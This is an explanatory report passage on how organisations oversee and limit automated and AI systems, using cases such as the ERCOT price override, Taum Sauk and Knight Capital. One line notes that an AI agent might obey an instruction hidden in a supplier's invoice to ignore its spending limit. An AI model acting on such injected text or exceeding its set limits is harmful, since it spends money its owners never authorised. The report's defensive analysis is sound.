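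They argue for keeping people in charge of crises mainly because AI learns from past data, and a cascade of failures across several networks may resemble nothing in those data. But they concede that stress narrows people's attention and makes them worse at handling complexity, and that a stream of alerts can overwhelm them. So their scheme gives people the most control when they are least able to use it. They recommend training in simulators, which should help, but they have not tested whether their way of dividing control between people and AI leads to better decisions than other ways would.

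The scheme also offers little guidance on financial decisions. Sharma and Pursiainen note that banking, finance and public administration use few robots, mostly to guard buildings, so the table has no row for a benefit payment or a securities trade. And the scheme treats approval as the safer choice when more is at stake, which is true only if the people who approve can recognise a bad proposal.

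### How well people catch a machine's errors

Automation bias can lead people to accept a wrong recommendation, or to miss a problem because the machine raised no alarm. In 2023 *Radiology* published an experiment in which 27 radiologists assessed 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. According to the EDPS, their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestion was wrong, whatever their level of experience.

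An explanation can make the problem worse. In a 2021 experiment, 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for patients described on paper. Their choices became less accurate when they received a wrong recommendation with a simple, limited explanation. A manager may likewise feel that she has checked an odd water transfer when she has only read a fluent justification for it.

*Confirmation bias* (2025) tested whether a machine could help people check its own work. Two groups were given long answers written by the language model GPT-4. Both could research the claims online, and one also received guidance from GPT-4 on how to do so. The paper concludes that it is difficult to meaningfully help judges who know that a system is usually correct.

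In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 policy documents, 23 of them laws or bills. He concluded that the vast majority of research suggests people cannot reliably provide the oversight these documents call for. Requiring it may therefore do harm by making a flawed algorithm look acceptable and letting suppliers and agencies shift the blame to a junior official.

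However, much of the evidence for automation bias comes from artificial settings. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. In several of the nine, online workers were paid to judge matters in which they had no stake or expertise, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. All four studies that did not find the bias gave specialists tasks that suited their work. Other studies that gave specialists realistic tasks found a much weaker bias.

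This is a fair objection to the more sweeping claims, although the radiologists were specialists too. In real work, unlike in many experiments, a system may fail so rarely that people have little reason to stay alert, and the EDPS warns that their vigilance declines over time. An experiment in which one in four answers is wrong may therefore overestimate how well the same people would do if only one in a hundred were wrong.

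People can also drift the other way. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reports Megan Stevenson's (2018) finding that judges in Kentucky adjusted to the recommendations of a tool for assessing defendants' risk, but later returned towards their old habits. So an office that measures its staff only during the first months could get a misleading result in either direction.

### When a reviewer makes a good machine worse

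The broadest evidence is a meta-analysis, a study that pools the results of many others. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled more than 300 results from over 100 experiments. They compared each combination of people and AI with whichever of the two did better alone, using a standard measure of effect size:

g ≈ (average of the combination − average of the better one alone) / standard deviation

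On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, by about a quarter of a standard deviation (pooled effect −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). Combining them brought gains where people were better than the AI and losses where the AI was better.

Such losses can arise in the same way as at the Maeslant barrier, where the people who repair failed closures can also spoil good ones. For example, reviewers who catch 40% of errors and spoil 1% of good proposals would cut a machine's error rate from 20% to about 13%. But if the machine were wrong only 1% of the time, they would raise its error rate to about 1.6%, because there would be far more good proposals to spoil than errors to catch.

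So it can be right to keep people out of individual decisions even when there is plenty of time for review, but only if a needless change and a missed error do about the same harm. If a needless change delays a payment by a day and a missed error empties a reservoir, review is worth having even when it increases the number of mistakes. Vaccaro and colleagues measured performance across whole tasks, so their average is weak evidence of how well a person would do if their only job were to stop a rare disaster.

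Green would make agencies show that their oversight works before they rely on it. An agency would have to justify the algorithm in writing, with evidence that the people overseeing it can do what the plan requires of them. The public would have to review and approve that justification before the agency could use the system. If the evidence is missing, he would keep the algorithm out of the decision. Critics could object that this might protect a bad status quo, since nobody demands such evidence for the unaided official. That objection is much weaker if the agency first tests the algorithm and the unaided official on the same cases, as it should anyway.

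### What an overseer needs

The EDPS adopts four conditions for human oversight from a 2024 paper by Sterz and colleagues. The overseer needs a way to intervene, enough information to judge the decision, the freedom to overrule it and intentions that fit the role. Legal duties of oversight mostly concern the first two conditions, and an organisation can formally meet those duties without meeting the other two conditions.

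Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's employment offices used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories that determined how much help they received. Advisers had the authority to change the category, but they had too many cases, too little training and no clear guidance on when to overrule the algorithm. Some local managers discouraged or forbade changes because they feared scrutiny from above. Telling a citizen that "an adviser makes the final decision" would have explained very little about how the decision was made.

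Whether the condition about intentions is met depends on what the organisation rewards. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, targets favoured the number of debt notices over their accuracy, and many employees processed notices without a proper review. If a water company pays its controllers by the volume delivered, they probably won't stop a pump because of a doubtful reading.

Gaudeul and colleagues (2025), at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, tested human oversight of AI with 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending. Some received recommendations from an AI system, either a version designed to reduce bias or one that was not, and others received none. The professionals were no more inclined to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put their employer's interests ahead of fairness. Oversight of this kind can't correct a system whose errors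 suit the organisation, so an outside auditor or the people affected would have to do it.

Some measures help reviewers when the other conditions are met. Research cited by the EDPS indicates that people trust a machine less blindly if they see it fail during training. If time allows, reviewers can record their own decision before they see the machine's. Two people can also assess the same case without knowing each other's answer. If each catches 40% of errors independently, together they catch 1 − 0.6², or 64%, for twice the work. The gain shrinks if the same display misleads them both, or if one merely countersigns the other's decision.

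An organisation also has to measure whether its overseers are catching errors. Auditors of Viogén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. That figure alone doesn't show whether the officers were careless, because the 5% they overruled may or may not have been the recommendations that were wrong.

Planting known errors is a better way to measure how many errors reviewers catch. Software at X-ray checkpoints inserts fake images of weapons into the pictures of luggage and immediately shows screeners whether they found them. An office could add errors to the proposals its staff review in the same way, as long as it removes any missed errors before the proposals take effect. If reviewers find 80 of 100 planted errors, they probably catch between about 70% and 90% of errors of that kind. The result is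 less informative about kinds of error nobody thought to plant.

### Sending uncertain cases to a person

Selective review reserves people's limited attention for uncertain cases. The system handles the cases it rates as certain and holds the rest until a person decides them. In a benefits office, for instance, it could refer a claim to a caseworker when income records don't match what the claimant declared.

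The numbers in this example are invented. A water and energy agency receives 2,000 machine proposals a day, of which 20 are wrong. A person needs three minutes to review one, so reviewing them all takes 100 hours, or more than twelve people working eight-hour shifts without breaks. Because 99 out of 100 proposals are fine, the reviewers get tired and catch 40% of the errors. If the system instead sends a reviewer only the 100 proposals it rates as least certain, and these contain 12 of the errors, one person can review them in five hours. The example assumes that she catches 80% of those errors, because they are now common enough to keep her alert.

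| | Review all 2,000 | Review the 100 least certain | The same, with mostly confident errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 100 hours | 5 hours | 5 hours |
| Errors among the cases reviewed | 20 | 12 | 4 |
| Catch rate | 40% | 80% | 80% |
| Errors found | 8 | 9.6 | 3.2 |
| Errors that get through | 12 | 10.4 | 16.8 |
| Share of good proposals a reviewer can spoil before the benefit is gone | 0.4% | 11% | 3% |

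Selective review finds more errors than full review in a twentieth of the time. It also remains useful when reviewers needlessly change a larger share of good proposals, as the bottom row shows. A selective reviewer sees only 88 good proposals, while someone who reviews everything sees 1,980 and cancels the benefit by needlessly changing one in 250.

The result depends on the higher catch rate, which is an assumption. If s is the share of all errors that lands in the pile and c is the catch rate there, selective review catches more errors than the full review in this example whenever s × c is above 40%. If s is 60%, the reviewer must catch more than two-thirds of the errors in the pile. If her catch rate stays at 40%, she finds 4.8 errors, fewer than the full review finds, though the full review takes 20 times as many hours.

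The scheme fails when the system's wrong answers have high confidence scores. The last column assumes that this happens in 16 of the 20 cases where the system is wrong, and the reviewer then finds only 3.2 errors. A sensor that drifts slowly, or a customer group that hardly appears in the training data, can produce such errors. The EDPS cautions that automated systems often cannot reliably assess their own limits, and that even a system that registers high uncertainty may carry on unless it has a mechanism for handing the case over.

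The agency should therefore check whether the confidence scores are calibrated, meaning that about 95% of the proposals rated 95% certain turn out to be right. If an AI agent built on a language model writes that it is sure, that statement is not a calibrated score. Scores can also be well calibrated on average but poorly calibrated for one district or one type of claimant, so the agency has to check these groups separately.

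Some triggers for review don't need a confidence score. The agency can send a reviewer every proposal above a certain amount, every reading outside the range in which it tested the system, and every case where a simpler formula gives a very different answer. It should also consider how much money is at risk. If it sorted cases only by uncertainty, reviewers would check a €200 payment with a 40% chance of error, which puts €80 at risk, before a €5 million payment with a 1% chance of error, which puts €50,000 at risk.

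To look for errors the triggers miss, a reviewer can check a random sample of 40 of the remaining 1,900 proposals each day, which takes two more hours. With eight confident errors among the 1,900, the sample would include one only about every six days, so it would catch almost none of them. But it can help the reviewer notice a sudden rise in errors. If a faulty data feed raised the number of confident errors to 100 a day, the sample would include about two each day, and the reviewer would have a good chance of noticing the problem within a day or two.

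If the agency checks the sample after the proposals have taken effect, the harm may already have happened, and people outside the sample may never learn of errors in their cases. This is tolerable for an overpayment that the agency can correct next month. But a decision it can't reverse, such as cutting off a household's heating in January, should be reviewed however high the system's confidence.

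### A price override in Texas that lasted too long

People can also do damage by overriding a machine, even when they start with a good reason. In Texas, a formula on ERCOT's computers raised the wholesale price of electricity as reserves fell, to attract more generation. The price was capped at $9,000 per megawatt-hour, the state's estimate of what customers would pay to avoid losing power.

In the early hours of 15 February 2021, during the winter storm, ERCOT began ordering blackouts. Almost half of the state's generating equipment had frozen and gone offline. The blackouts reached about 20 gigawatts and affected some 4 million customers, according to S&P Global. With supply so short, the price should have been at the maximum, but at times it fell to about $1,200. ERCOT was holding some power in reserve to keep the grid stable, and it believed the pricing formula treated these reserves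 as a sign that the blackouts were over. According to a summary by court staff of the Supreme Court of Texas case *Pub. Util. Comm’n of Tex v. Luminant Energy Co*, the algorithm did not account for the blackouts.

The Public Utility Commission, which oversees ERCOT, met that evening and ordered it to include the disconnected demand in the price. People are supposed to notice this kind of mistake, because the formula had left out something everyone in the state could see. ERCOT carried out the order by entering an amount of missing demand into the formula by hand.

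London Economics International's *Analysis of ERCOT market prices during February 2021 winter storm event* (2021) traced that number over time. At 22:15 on 15 February it was 19,000 megawatts, equal to the blackouts at the time, and it roughly followed them for two days. From 20:45 on 17 February it stayed at 20,000 megawatts, although the blackouts were ending. ERCOT ended the last of them at 23:55 that night but kept the false number until 9:00 on 19 February. The price stayed at or near its maximum for about 33 hours with no blackouts to justify it.

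The cost is disputed, partly because the published figures measure different things. Potomac Economics (2021), the market's independent monitor, calculated that energy was overpriced by $16 billion in those hours, but estimated that its recommended corrections would change payments through ERCOT by $5.1 billion. The first figure is larger because many suppliers owned power plants or had bought electricity in advance, so the high price did not change what they paid for most of their supply.

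| Part of the $5.1 billion | Amount |
|---|---|
| Net purchases and sales of energy at the inflated price | $3.2 billion |
| Payments to generators for energy that nobody needed or produced | $1.0 billion |
| Reserve services priced above $9,000, a separate error | $0.9 billion |

Only about $4.2 billion of this comes from keeping the price up too long. The estimate also leaves out contracts settled outside ERCOT, so it doesn't cover everyone who lost money. The second row of the table best shows that the high price was no longer needed to attract supply during those hours. ERCOT had more generation online than it needed, at offers far below $9,000, and had to compensate the owners for profits they would have made by producing more.

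London Economics estimated that without the Commission's orders the price would have averaged $2,404 over the whole period, against an actual average of $8,982. For 18 February, after the blackouts, it estimated $758. Vistra, a power company with an interest in the outcome, paid for this work. The calculation also reruns the market without the orders, so it can't show whether some generators would have shut down at the lower price. But London Economics and the monitor both concluded that the price was far too high in the hours after the blackouts.

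ERCOT had some reason to charge the whole market $9,000. The grid had just come within five minutes of a collapse that could have left Texas without power for weeks, and ERCOT had told the market that the emergency would last until the morning of 19 February. Potomac Economics accepted that generators could have understood this as an instruction to keep running, and it did not oppose paying those whose costs would exceed their income at corrected prices. Those payments would have kept the plants available for much less than charging everyone $9,000.

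Luminant, a Vistra subsidiary that buys and sells power, said it had lost a net $1 billion on purchases during the storm, and challenged the orders in court. In March 2023 an appeals court ruled that the Commission had exceeded its authority. The Texas Supreme Court reversed that ruling 7-0 in June 2024, as E&E News' *Court finds Texas was right to max out electricity prices* reported.

The ruling is narrower than that title suggests. Chief Justice Hecht wrote that the law allowed the Commission to put the grid's reliability ahead of competitive prices, and that it was the Commission's job to decide when. He expressly declined to judge whether the orders were necessary, or whether the price or the earlier blackouts had saved the grid. The court made no finding on the hours after the blackouts, when, in the monitor's view, ERCOT was no longer following the orders.

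Correcting the bills afterwards proved harder than preventing the error would have been. The Commission's chairman at the time said the bills could not be corrected. According to the law firm Reed Smith, the court decided that they could be, but did not have to be. By then some utilities had gone bankrupt and all three commissioners had resigned.

The Commission later approved a rule that sets the price at the maximum whenever ERCOT cuts customers off for lack of supply. This divides the work sensibly between people, who decided that blackouts should count in the price, and software, which can detect from the grid's data when they begin and end. An expiry time offers similar protection for an override that no rule covers yet. If the number entered on 15 February had expired every hour, someone at ERCOT would have had to confirm, more than 30 times after the last blackout ended, that customers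 were still without power.

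## Limit what the system can do and prepare a fallback

An expiry time on an override works even if nobody notices the mistake. Automated systems need limits that do the same.

An operating limit has to be enforced by something other than the system it restrains. Suppose an office instructs an AI agent to spend at most €10,000 a month. The agent may lose track of the total, or follow an instruction in a supplier's invoice to ignore the limit. If the office instead gives the agent an account that holds only €10,000, the bank will refuse any payment beyond that. The office also needs a fallback, either a simpler program or a manual procedure, to keep paying urgent bills if the agent stops.

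### What each limit prevents

| Limit | Example | Failure it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Bound on a physical setting | A gate can't open more than 60% | One extreme command |
| Limit on the speed of change | A pump's output can change by at most 5% a minute | A sudden swing that damages equipment or that others can't follow |
| Spending cap | An account with a fixed balance | Small errors that add up to a ruinous loss |
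| Independent sensor | A second level gauge of a different type | A correct response to a false reading |
| Stop function | A switch that cuts the power to the pumps | Harm that continues after people have noticed it |
| Simple verified controller | A fixed rule that keeps the water between two marks | A resource that nobody is managing after the learned system stops |

Limiting the size of each action does little to limit the total. An agent that can pay up to €500 at a time can still lose €500,000 in a thousand payments, so a spending cap has to cover a whole period and every account the agent can reach. Limits on the speed of change give people time to react. If a reservoir has 60 centimetres to spare and the pumps can't raise the water by more than 1 centimetre a minute, staff have an hour to find out what is wrong. A stop button should act directly on the equipment, because faulty software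 may not carry out a stop command.

### One control cycle, step by step

Learned controllers can do badly when conditions change. *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents* (2025) describes tests of an AI controller on a small simulated power network while other programs disturbed it. One of these programs reduced three measures of the controller's performance to below 30% of their undisturbed values. A real grid is far larger, so the exact figures may not carry over.

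The Simplex architecture lets an operator use a learned controller without relying on it for safety. Lui Sha described the design in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). The learned controller runs the equipment while conditions are safe, and a separate checker switches to a much simpler controller before they become unsafe. Engineers only have to verify the checker and the simple controller, which can be short enough to prove correct. Sha's example was the Boeing 777, whose secondary flight controller used control laws from the older 747.

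In this invented example, a reservoir has a wall 10 metres high. A learned controller sets the pumping rate every five minutes to use electricity when it is cheap. Each cycle goes as follows.

1. Two gauges measure the water level. If they differ by more than 10 centimetres, the checker stops the pumps and alerts an operator.
2. The learned controller proposes a pumping rate.
3. The simple controller calculates its own rate by a fixed rule, which is to pump below 9.5 metres and stop above that. It runs in every cycle so that it is always ready.
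4. The checker cuts the learned controller's proposal back to the pumps' permitted range and speed of change.
5. The checker tests whether the simple controller could still prevent an overflow if it had to take over in the next cycle.
6. If the test succeeds, the learned controller's rate goes to the pumps. If it fails, the simple controller's rate goes to them and an operator receives an alarm.

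The test in step 5 is:

h + e + r(Δ + s) < H

h is the measured level, e is the gauge's largest possible error, r is the fastest rise the pumps can cause, Δ is the time until the next check, s is the time the pumps take to stop and H is the height of the wall. Suppose H is 10 metres, e is 10 centimetres, r is 2 centimetres a minute, and Δ and s are five minutes each. At a measured 9.6 metres the sum is 9.9, so the learned controller keeps control. At 9.75 metres the sum is 10.05, so the simple controller takes over while the measured level is still 25 centimetres below the top.

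The formula uses the fastest possible rise, so it holds whatever the learned controller proposes. As a result, the learned controller can't use the top 30 centimetres of the reservoir. A more accurate gauge or pumps that stop faster would recover some of that space. The learned controller should regain control only at a clearly lower level, such as 9.4 metres, because otherwise control could switch back and forth every few minutes.

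Power grids already have much of the equipment needed for monitoring and fallback. *Assured autonomy* (2025) treats both as part of a grid's design and argues that AI components should fit in with them.

### What nine security agencies advise

In December 2025, nine security agencies from seven countries, including the US cybersecurity agency CISA, published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means the computers that control physical equipment such as dams and treatment plants. The advice mainly covers machine learning, language models and AI agents. The agencies first ask owners to consider whether an established technology would do the job.

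The agencies advise owners to limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, both for safety and because an AI system may respond too slowly for the equipment. They also warn that when AI controls a process directly, a problem can grow before operators know about it. If AI is changing the control logic, the owner should therefore add points at which a person has to step in, such as when a value crosses a safety threshold. The agencies say language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions".

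Every process that uses AI should be able to revert to conventional automation or manual operation. Owners should set thresholds for leaving AI mode, such as a minimum level of performance, and their emergency plans should explain how to bypass or replace the AI. Where possible, the equipment should send data to the AI without giving it a permanent connection back in, because software that can only read data can't operate equipment such as valves.

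The advice is voluntary and doesn't say what the thresholds should be. For the invented reservoir, an owner might leave AI mode if the learned controller produces no valid proposal for two cycles, or if the checker intervenes three times in a week. The advice also gives less help to owners who want AI to operate equipment than to those who want it to make recommendations. In CISA's worked example of monitoring, the AI can only read data and recommend when to do maintenance.

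Keeping a human in the loop can cause delay, so for a task that fails the time test, the owner has to rely on limits and a fast automatic fallback.

### Taum Sauk, where the backups were too high

The upper reservoir of the Taum Sauk power plant stood on a levelled mountaintop in Missouri. Pumps filled it when demand for electricity was low, and the water later ran back down through turbines. Operators ran the pumps remotely, and nobody was at the reservoir to check for overfilling, according to the Southeast Missourian. The controls used fixed rules, not machine learning.

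Early on 14 December 2005, the pumps overfilled the reservoir. Water ran over the wall, the rock bank underneath gave way, and the reservoir emptied within about 25 minutes. Courthouse News reported that the flood washed away a state park caretaker's house and injured the family of five, but nobody died.

Hendron, Ehasz and Paul investigated the technical causes of the breach for FERC in *Taum Sauk Upper Dam Breach* (2006). The sensors hung inside plastic pipes and measured the water level from the pressure of the water above them. When the owner, Ameren, lined the reservoir in 2004, it did not bolt the pipes to the wall because the bolts would have pierced the lining. The pipes later moved, probably because of the flow from the pumps, and pulled the sensors upwards. With less water above them, the sensors showed a level about four feet too low.

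| Point | Height in feet |
|---|---|
| Reading when the last pump stopped | 1,593.7 |
| Automatic stop for the last pump | 1,594.0 |
| Lowest point of the wall | 1,597.0 |
| Lower backup probe | about 1,597.4 |
| Higher backup probe | about 1,597.6 |
| Likely peak of the water | 1,597.4 to 1,597.7 |

An operator stopped the last pump by hand, just before it would have stopped automatically. Human supervision did not help because the operator relied on the same false reading as the machine.

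The two backup probes were supposed to stop the pumps when water touched them. They were first installed about a foot below the lowest point of the wall, and either one could stop the pumps. Ameren's staff later changed the program so that both had to be wet for 60 seconds, and someone moved the probes higher. Water could then pour over the low part of the wall without reaching the higher probe. The delay mattered much less, because one pump needed about 15 minutes to raise the water by a foot, so 60 seconds added less than an inch.

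Taum Sauk lacked a hard upper limit, a stop that used a separate measurement and took effect before the water reached the lowest point of the wall. It also had no spillway, a channel that lets surplus water escape safely without sensors or software.

Either of two simple comparisons could have revealed the fault and triggered an automatic stop. On the morning before the flood, with the pumps off, a pressure gauge in the power station indicated a level 4.2 feet higher than the reservoir's sensors did. During pumping that night, the reading stayed flat for 12 minutes, when two pumps should have raised the water by about two feet.

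Staff had known for weeks that the readings were too low. In late September they found the water within four inches of the top of the wall, and in October they lowered the automatic stops by two feet. By December the readings were too low by about twice that much. Ameren blamed waves for the water that came over the wall in September. It said it had not told FERC because it did not think it had to.

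Hendron and colleagues expected FERC to use their conclusions when it reviewed other pumped-storage reservoirs without spillways. Ameren's rebuilt reservoir has an overflow structure. Missouri's utility regulator recommended that Ameren put one person in charge of safety at all its power plants. Since 2022 FERC has required owners of the more hazardous dams it regulates to have a written safety programme with a named person in charge.

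### Knight Capital, where nothing enforced the limit

Knight Capital was a broker that handled about 10% of trading in US-listed shares. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, traces the failure of Knight's trading controls to a software update. A technician copied new code to seven servers but missed the eighth, which still held a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003.

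On 1 August 2012 customer orders activated the old function. It was supposed to stop once it had traded the number of shares a customer wanted, but Knight had moved the part that kept count and had not retested the function, so the server kept sending orders. In about 45 minutes it turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades, and Knight lost over $460 million.

Knight had no automatic control to stop it from sending orders when its total position grew too large. It had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares were accumulating, but no program enforced it. The firm ended up holding about $3.5 billion of shares and owing $3.15 billion of shares it had sold without owning them. If these positions grew at a steady pace, they passed $2 million in less than a second.

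An even simpler check, comparing the shares customers ordered with the shares the server traded, could have stopped the server as soon as it exceeded the first order. Knight instead relied on people to watch a screen that showed positions but not their limits and fell behind when trading was heavy. Before the market opened, Knight's system had also sent staff 97 emails with an error message. Nobody acted on them, because Knight had not designed them as alerts.

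Knight had no procedure for stopping, either. Its technicians tried to repair the software while it stayed connected to the market. They made things worse by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working.

At the time of Knight's failure, the SEC's market access rule, adopted in 2010, already required brokers to have controls against erroneous and duplicate orders and against orders above preset credit and capital thresholds, as the law firm WilmerHale explains. The failure led to the first enforcement action under that rule, and Knight agreed to pay $12 million, according to the SEC (2013). In 2014 the SEC adopted rules on testing and backup for exchanges and other central market systems, but these rules don't cover most brokers.

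An inspector would have learned more by asking Knight to show the $2 million limit blocking an order than by reading a document that listed the limit.

### When every system stays within its limits

Even good limits on each system may not protect a shared resource. Suppose a grid has 200 large batteries, and each can change its output by at most 5 megawatts a minute. If the batteries act independently, most of their changes cancel out, and the total typically changes by about 5 × √200, or 70 megawatts a minute. If all 200 respond to the same price, the total can change by 1,000 megawatts a minute, even though every battery stays within its limit.

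The flash crash of 6 May 2010 shows how automated systems can amplify one another's effects. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, a joint report by the SEC and the US futures regulator, describes a program that a fund company used to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, with no limit on price or time.

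High-frequency traders bought many of the contracts and quickly resold them to one another. This increased the trading volume, so the program sold faster. In one 14-second period, these traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts, but together they bought only about 200 more than they sold. The futures exchange's safeguard then paused trading for five seconds. Buyers returned, and the price began to recover.

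The disturbance had meanwhile spread to individual shares. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from those of a few minutes earlier. The importance of the one large order is disputed, and a London trader later pleaded guilty to manipulating the same futures market over several years. But a price limit in the selling program and a market-wide pause would both have reduced the risk, whoever started the fall.

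The United States already had market-wide halts, but they took effect only after a fall of at least 10%, and the Dow Jones index fell only about 9%. Regulators and exchanges first introduced pauses for individual shares. In 2013 they replaced these pauses with price bands that block trades too far from the recent price, and lowered the thresholds for halting the whole market. A fall of 7% or 13% in the S&P 500 now normally stops trading for 15 minutes, and a fall of 20% ends it for the day. The 7% halt took effect four times in March 2020.

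RAND's simulations suggest that a power grid could have a similar problem. Performance slipped when enough operators could use AI to consider a wider range of options. Tapia and colleagues gave AI to one, three, six, ten or twelve power plants and the same number of buyers. They ran each setting 50 times, with 1,000 turns per run.

An operator in the model chooses option a with probability

Pr(a) = exp(T × u(a)) / Σ exp(T × u(b))

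where u is an option's payoff, the sum covers all the options b open to the operator, and T determines how strongly the operator favours the best one. A bad option therefore keeps a small chance of selection. Operators without AI could only choose settings close to their current one, so their mistakes were small. Operators with AI could choose any setting, and the others often couldn't make up for a very large mistake.

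| Setting | Where the system ended up (0 is about the best possible) |
|---|---|
| One or three AI operators on each side | about −15,000 on average |
| Runs that slipped into the worse state, more common with six or more on each side | about −4,500,000 |
| AI operators limited to settings near their current one | about −970,000 |

Limiting the AI operators to small steps removed the instability, but the final result was about 60 times worse than with a few unrestricted AI operators. Tapia and colleagues suggest that a looser limit might achieve more.

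The simulations depend on strong assumptions. The model leaves out overloaded lines and blackouts, and it assumes that people consider only small changes. The researchers also could not fully reproduce the published model on which they based theirs. In that earlier model, every operator can consider every option, and some of the researchers' runs of it also entered the worse state. The wide range of options therefore seems to explain the result better than the use of AI does, and people with the same freedom would do equally badly in this model.

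To tell how close a real grid is to such a point, a regulator needs to know how many operators use AI and what they use it for. RAND recommends that regulators require power companies to report any use of AI in the electricity system.

### What limits cost

Limits sometimes stop a system that was working properly. The Southeast Missourian reported that an Ameren engineer thought staff had probably raised the Taum Sauk probes because waves kept hitting them and causing false alarms. Requiring both probes to be wet also helps avoid false alarms, but it weakens the protection.

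Suppose that each sensor misses 1% of real overfills and gives a false alarm on 2% of nights, and that the sensors fail independently.

| The pumps stop when | Real overfills missed | False stops |
|---|---|---|
| The only sensor signals | 1% | 7 a year |
| Either of two sensors signals | 0.01% | 14 a year |
| Both of two sensors signal | 2% | 1 in 7 years |
| At least two of three sensors signal | 0.03% | 1 in 2 to 3 years |

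If the reservoir would overfill once in ten years, a single sensor produces about 70 false stops for every real one. CISA warns that false alarms distract operators and can lead to further errors. A third sensor costs money, but it reduces both missed overfills and false stops. A wave could still wet all three probes at once, so at least one sensor should be a different type.

Limits also reduce output. At Taum Sauk, every additional foot of water meant more electricity to sell, and the Southeast Missourian reported that the superintendent felt pressure from his bosses after he ordered a slightly lower level. The top foot of the reservoir held enough water to generate about 40 megawatt-hours. Keeping the water two feet lower would have reduced sales by roughly $1.2 million a year, assuming a price of $50 per megawatt-hour and 300 fillings a year. The net loss would have been smaller, because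 Ameren would also have spent less on pumping. The clean-up alone cost Ameren $40 million, more than 30 times the annual loss in sales.

The drawbacks of a safety limit are visible every day, while its benefit may not appear for decades. The people responsible for output should therefore not be able to loosen a limit unless someone else approves the change and records the reason. Hendron and colleagues found no document that explained when or why anyone had raised the probes.

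Stopping can be dangerous. Turning off the pumps that fill a reservoir keeps it from overfilling, but turning off drainage pumps during heavy rain floods the land they protect. Some gates have no single safe position, because they should open when the river is high and close when the sea is high. The fallback for these gates needs a simple rule and its own working sensor.

Many small shutdowns can also add up to a large failure. In August 2016 a wildfire in southern California caused short circuits on transmission lines. Some solar plants disconnected because they measured a severe drop in the grid's frequency when it had barely changed, and others stopped because the voltage had dipped. The grid lost about 1,200 megawatts in total. The body that sets reliability standards for North American grids then recommended that solar plants wait briefly before disconnecting over a frequency reading.

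Trading halts have a comparable problem, since investors who expect a halt may rush to sell before it begins. In January 2016 China introduced a 15-minute halt after a 5% fall in share prices and a closure for the day after a 7% fall. Both were triggered on the first day of trading. Three days later the market closed after less than half an hour, and the authorities suspended the rule. The thresholds were so close that investors had a strong reason to sell as soon as trading resumed after the first halt.

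Stopping a trading program doesn't remove the risk it has taken on. When Knight's server stopped, the firm still held positions worth billions of dollars that it had to close. A company that gives software a budget therefore needs to plan for what happens after a shutdown, including who may cancel the software's orders, sell what it has bought and pay the suppliers it has hired.

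## Hand over authority in stages

Limits and a fallback don't show whether a system does the job well. To find out, an organisation can start the system with no authority and add a little each time the evidence supports it.

### Five stages

| Stage | What the system does | Evidence for moving on | Signs for stepping back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Manages an artificial resource | It beats the present method in ordinary and extreme conditions and breaks no hard limit | The good results depend on one doubtful assumption |
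| Running alongside people | Receives real data and records what it would have done | Independent reviewers prefer its answers where it disagrees with staff | Real data differ from the simulation, or one group gets most of the errors |
| Advice | Recommends, while people decide | Results improve compared with periods without the advice | Staff accept planted errors or stop reading the advice |
| Action within narrow limits | Acts on a small part of the resource | Results hold through a full cycle, such as a winter or a budget year, and the fallback works in drills | The limits step in often, or the system acts outside its authority |
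| Wider authority | Acts on more of the resource | The same checks continue for as long as it runs | A new version, new conditions, or more errors than agreed |

Before the trial starts, the people running it should write down the figures that would move it to the next stage or back to the previous one, so that they can't explain away a bad month.

Running a system alongside people costs little and harms nobody, because its decisions have no effect. Suppose a benefits office has a system decide 2,000 real claims this way while officials decide the same claims as usual. Each claim is either payable or not, and the system and the officials agree on 1,900. Reviewers who don't know which answer came from the system examine the other 100 and find the system right in 60. On those 100 claims, the system therefore made 40 errors and the officials made 60. The reviewers should also check a sample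 of the 1,900, because the system may have learned the officials' mistakes from old files.

This method works less well when a decision changes what happens next. For example, if the agent would have offered a supplier a lower price, no one can observe how the supplier would have replied.

Results from one stage can also be a misleading guide to how the system will perform at the next. While staff correct the system's advice, the results reflect their corrections as well as the advice, and the errors they catch will go uncorrected once they stop checking. The office therefore needs to record what the system proposed as well as what people did.

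Going slowly also costs money. If a system would save a hospital €1,000 a day, a year of trials costs €365,000 in lost savings. The trials are worth that cost only if they could reveal something that would change the decision.

### Google's data centres, from advice to direct control

Data centres use pumps, chillers and cooling towers to remove the heat their servers produce. In 2016 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, reported that machine-learning recommendations had cut the energy used for cooling in a live data centre by 40%. Its researchers had trained neural networks on past readings from thousands of sensors. Some networks predicted the data centre's energy efficiency, and others predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour so that the system would not recommend actions that broke operating limits.

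The efficiency measure was power usage effectiveness, or PUE:

PUE = energy used by the whole building / energy used by its computers

The part of a PUE above 1 is overhead, and DeepMind reported cutting it by 15%. In a building with a PUE of 1.12, for example, that cut would lower the PUE to about 1.10 and save 1.6% of the building's total electricity use. A supplier could truthfully advertise the same result as a saving of 40%, 15% or 1.6%.

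DeepMind tested the system by turning its recommendations on and off. This is a good design because the weather and the computers' workload are similar in both conditions, but the published graph covers only one day.

Two years later Google let the system control the cooling directly. According to *Safety-first AI for autonomous data center cooling and industrial control* (Gasparik, Gamble and Gao, 2018), carrying out each recommendation by hand took too much effort, and the operators had asked whether they could get similar savings without it. Every five minutes the new system reads the sensors, predicts how possible actions would affect energy use and chooses the best ones that satisfy its safety constraints.

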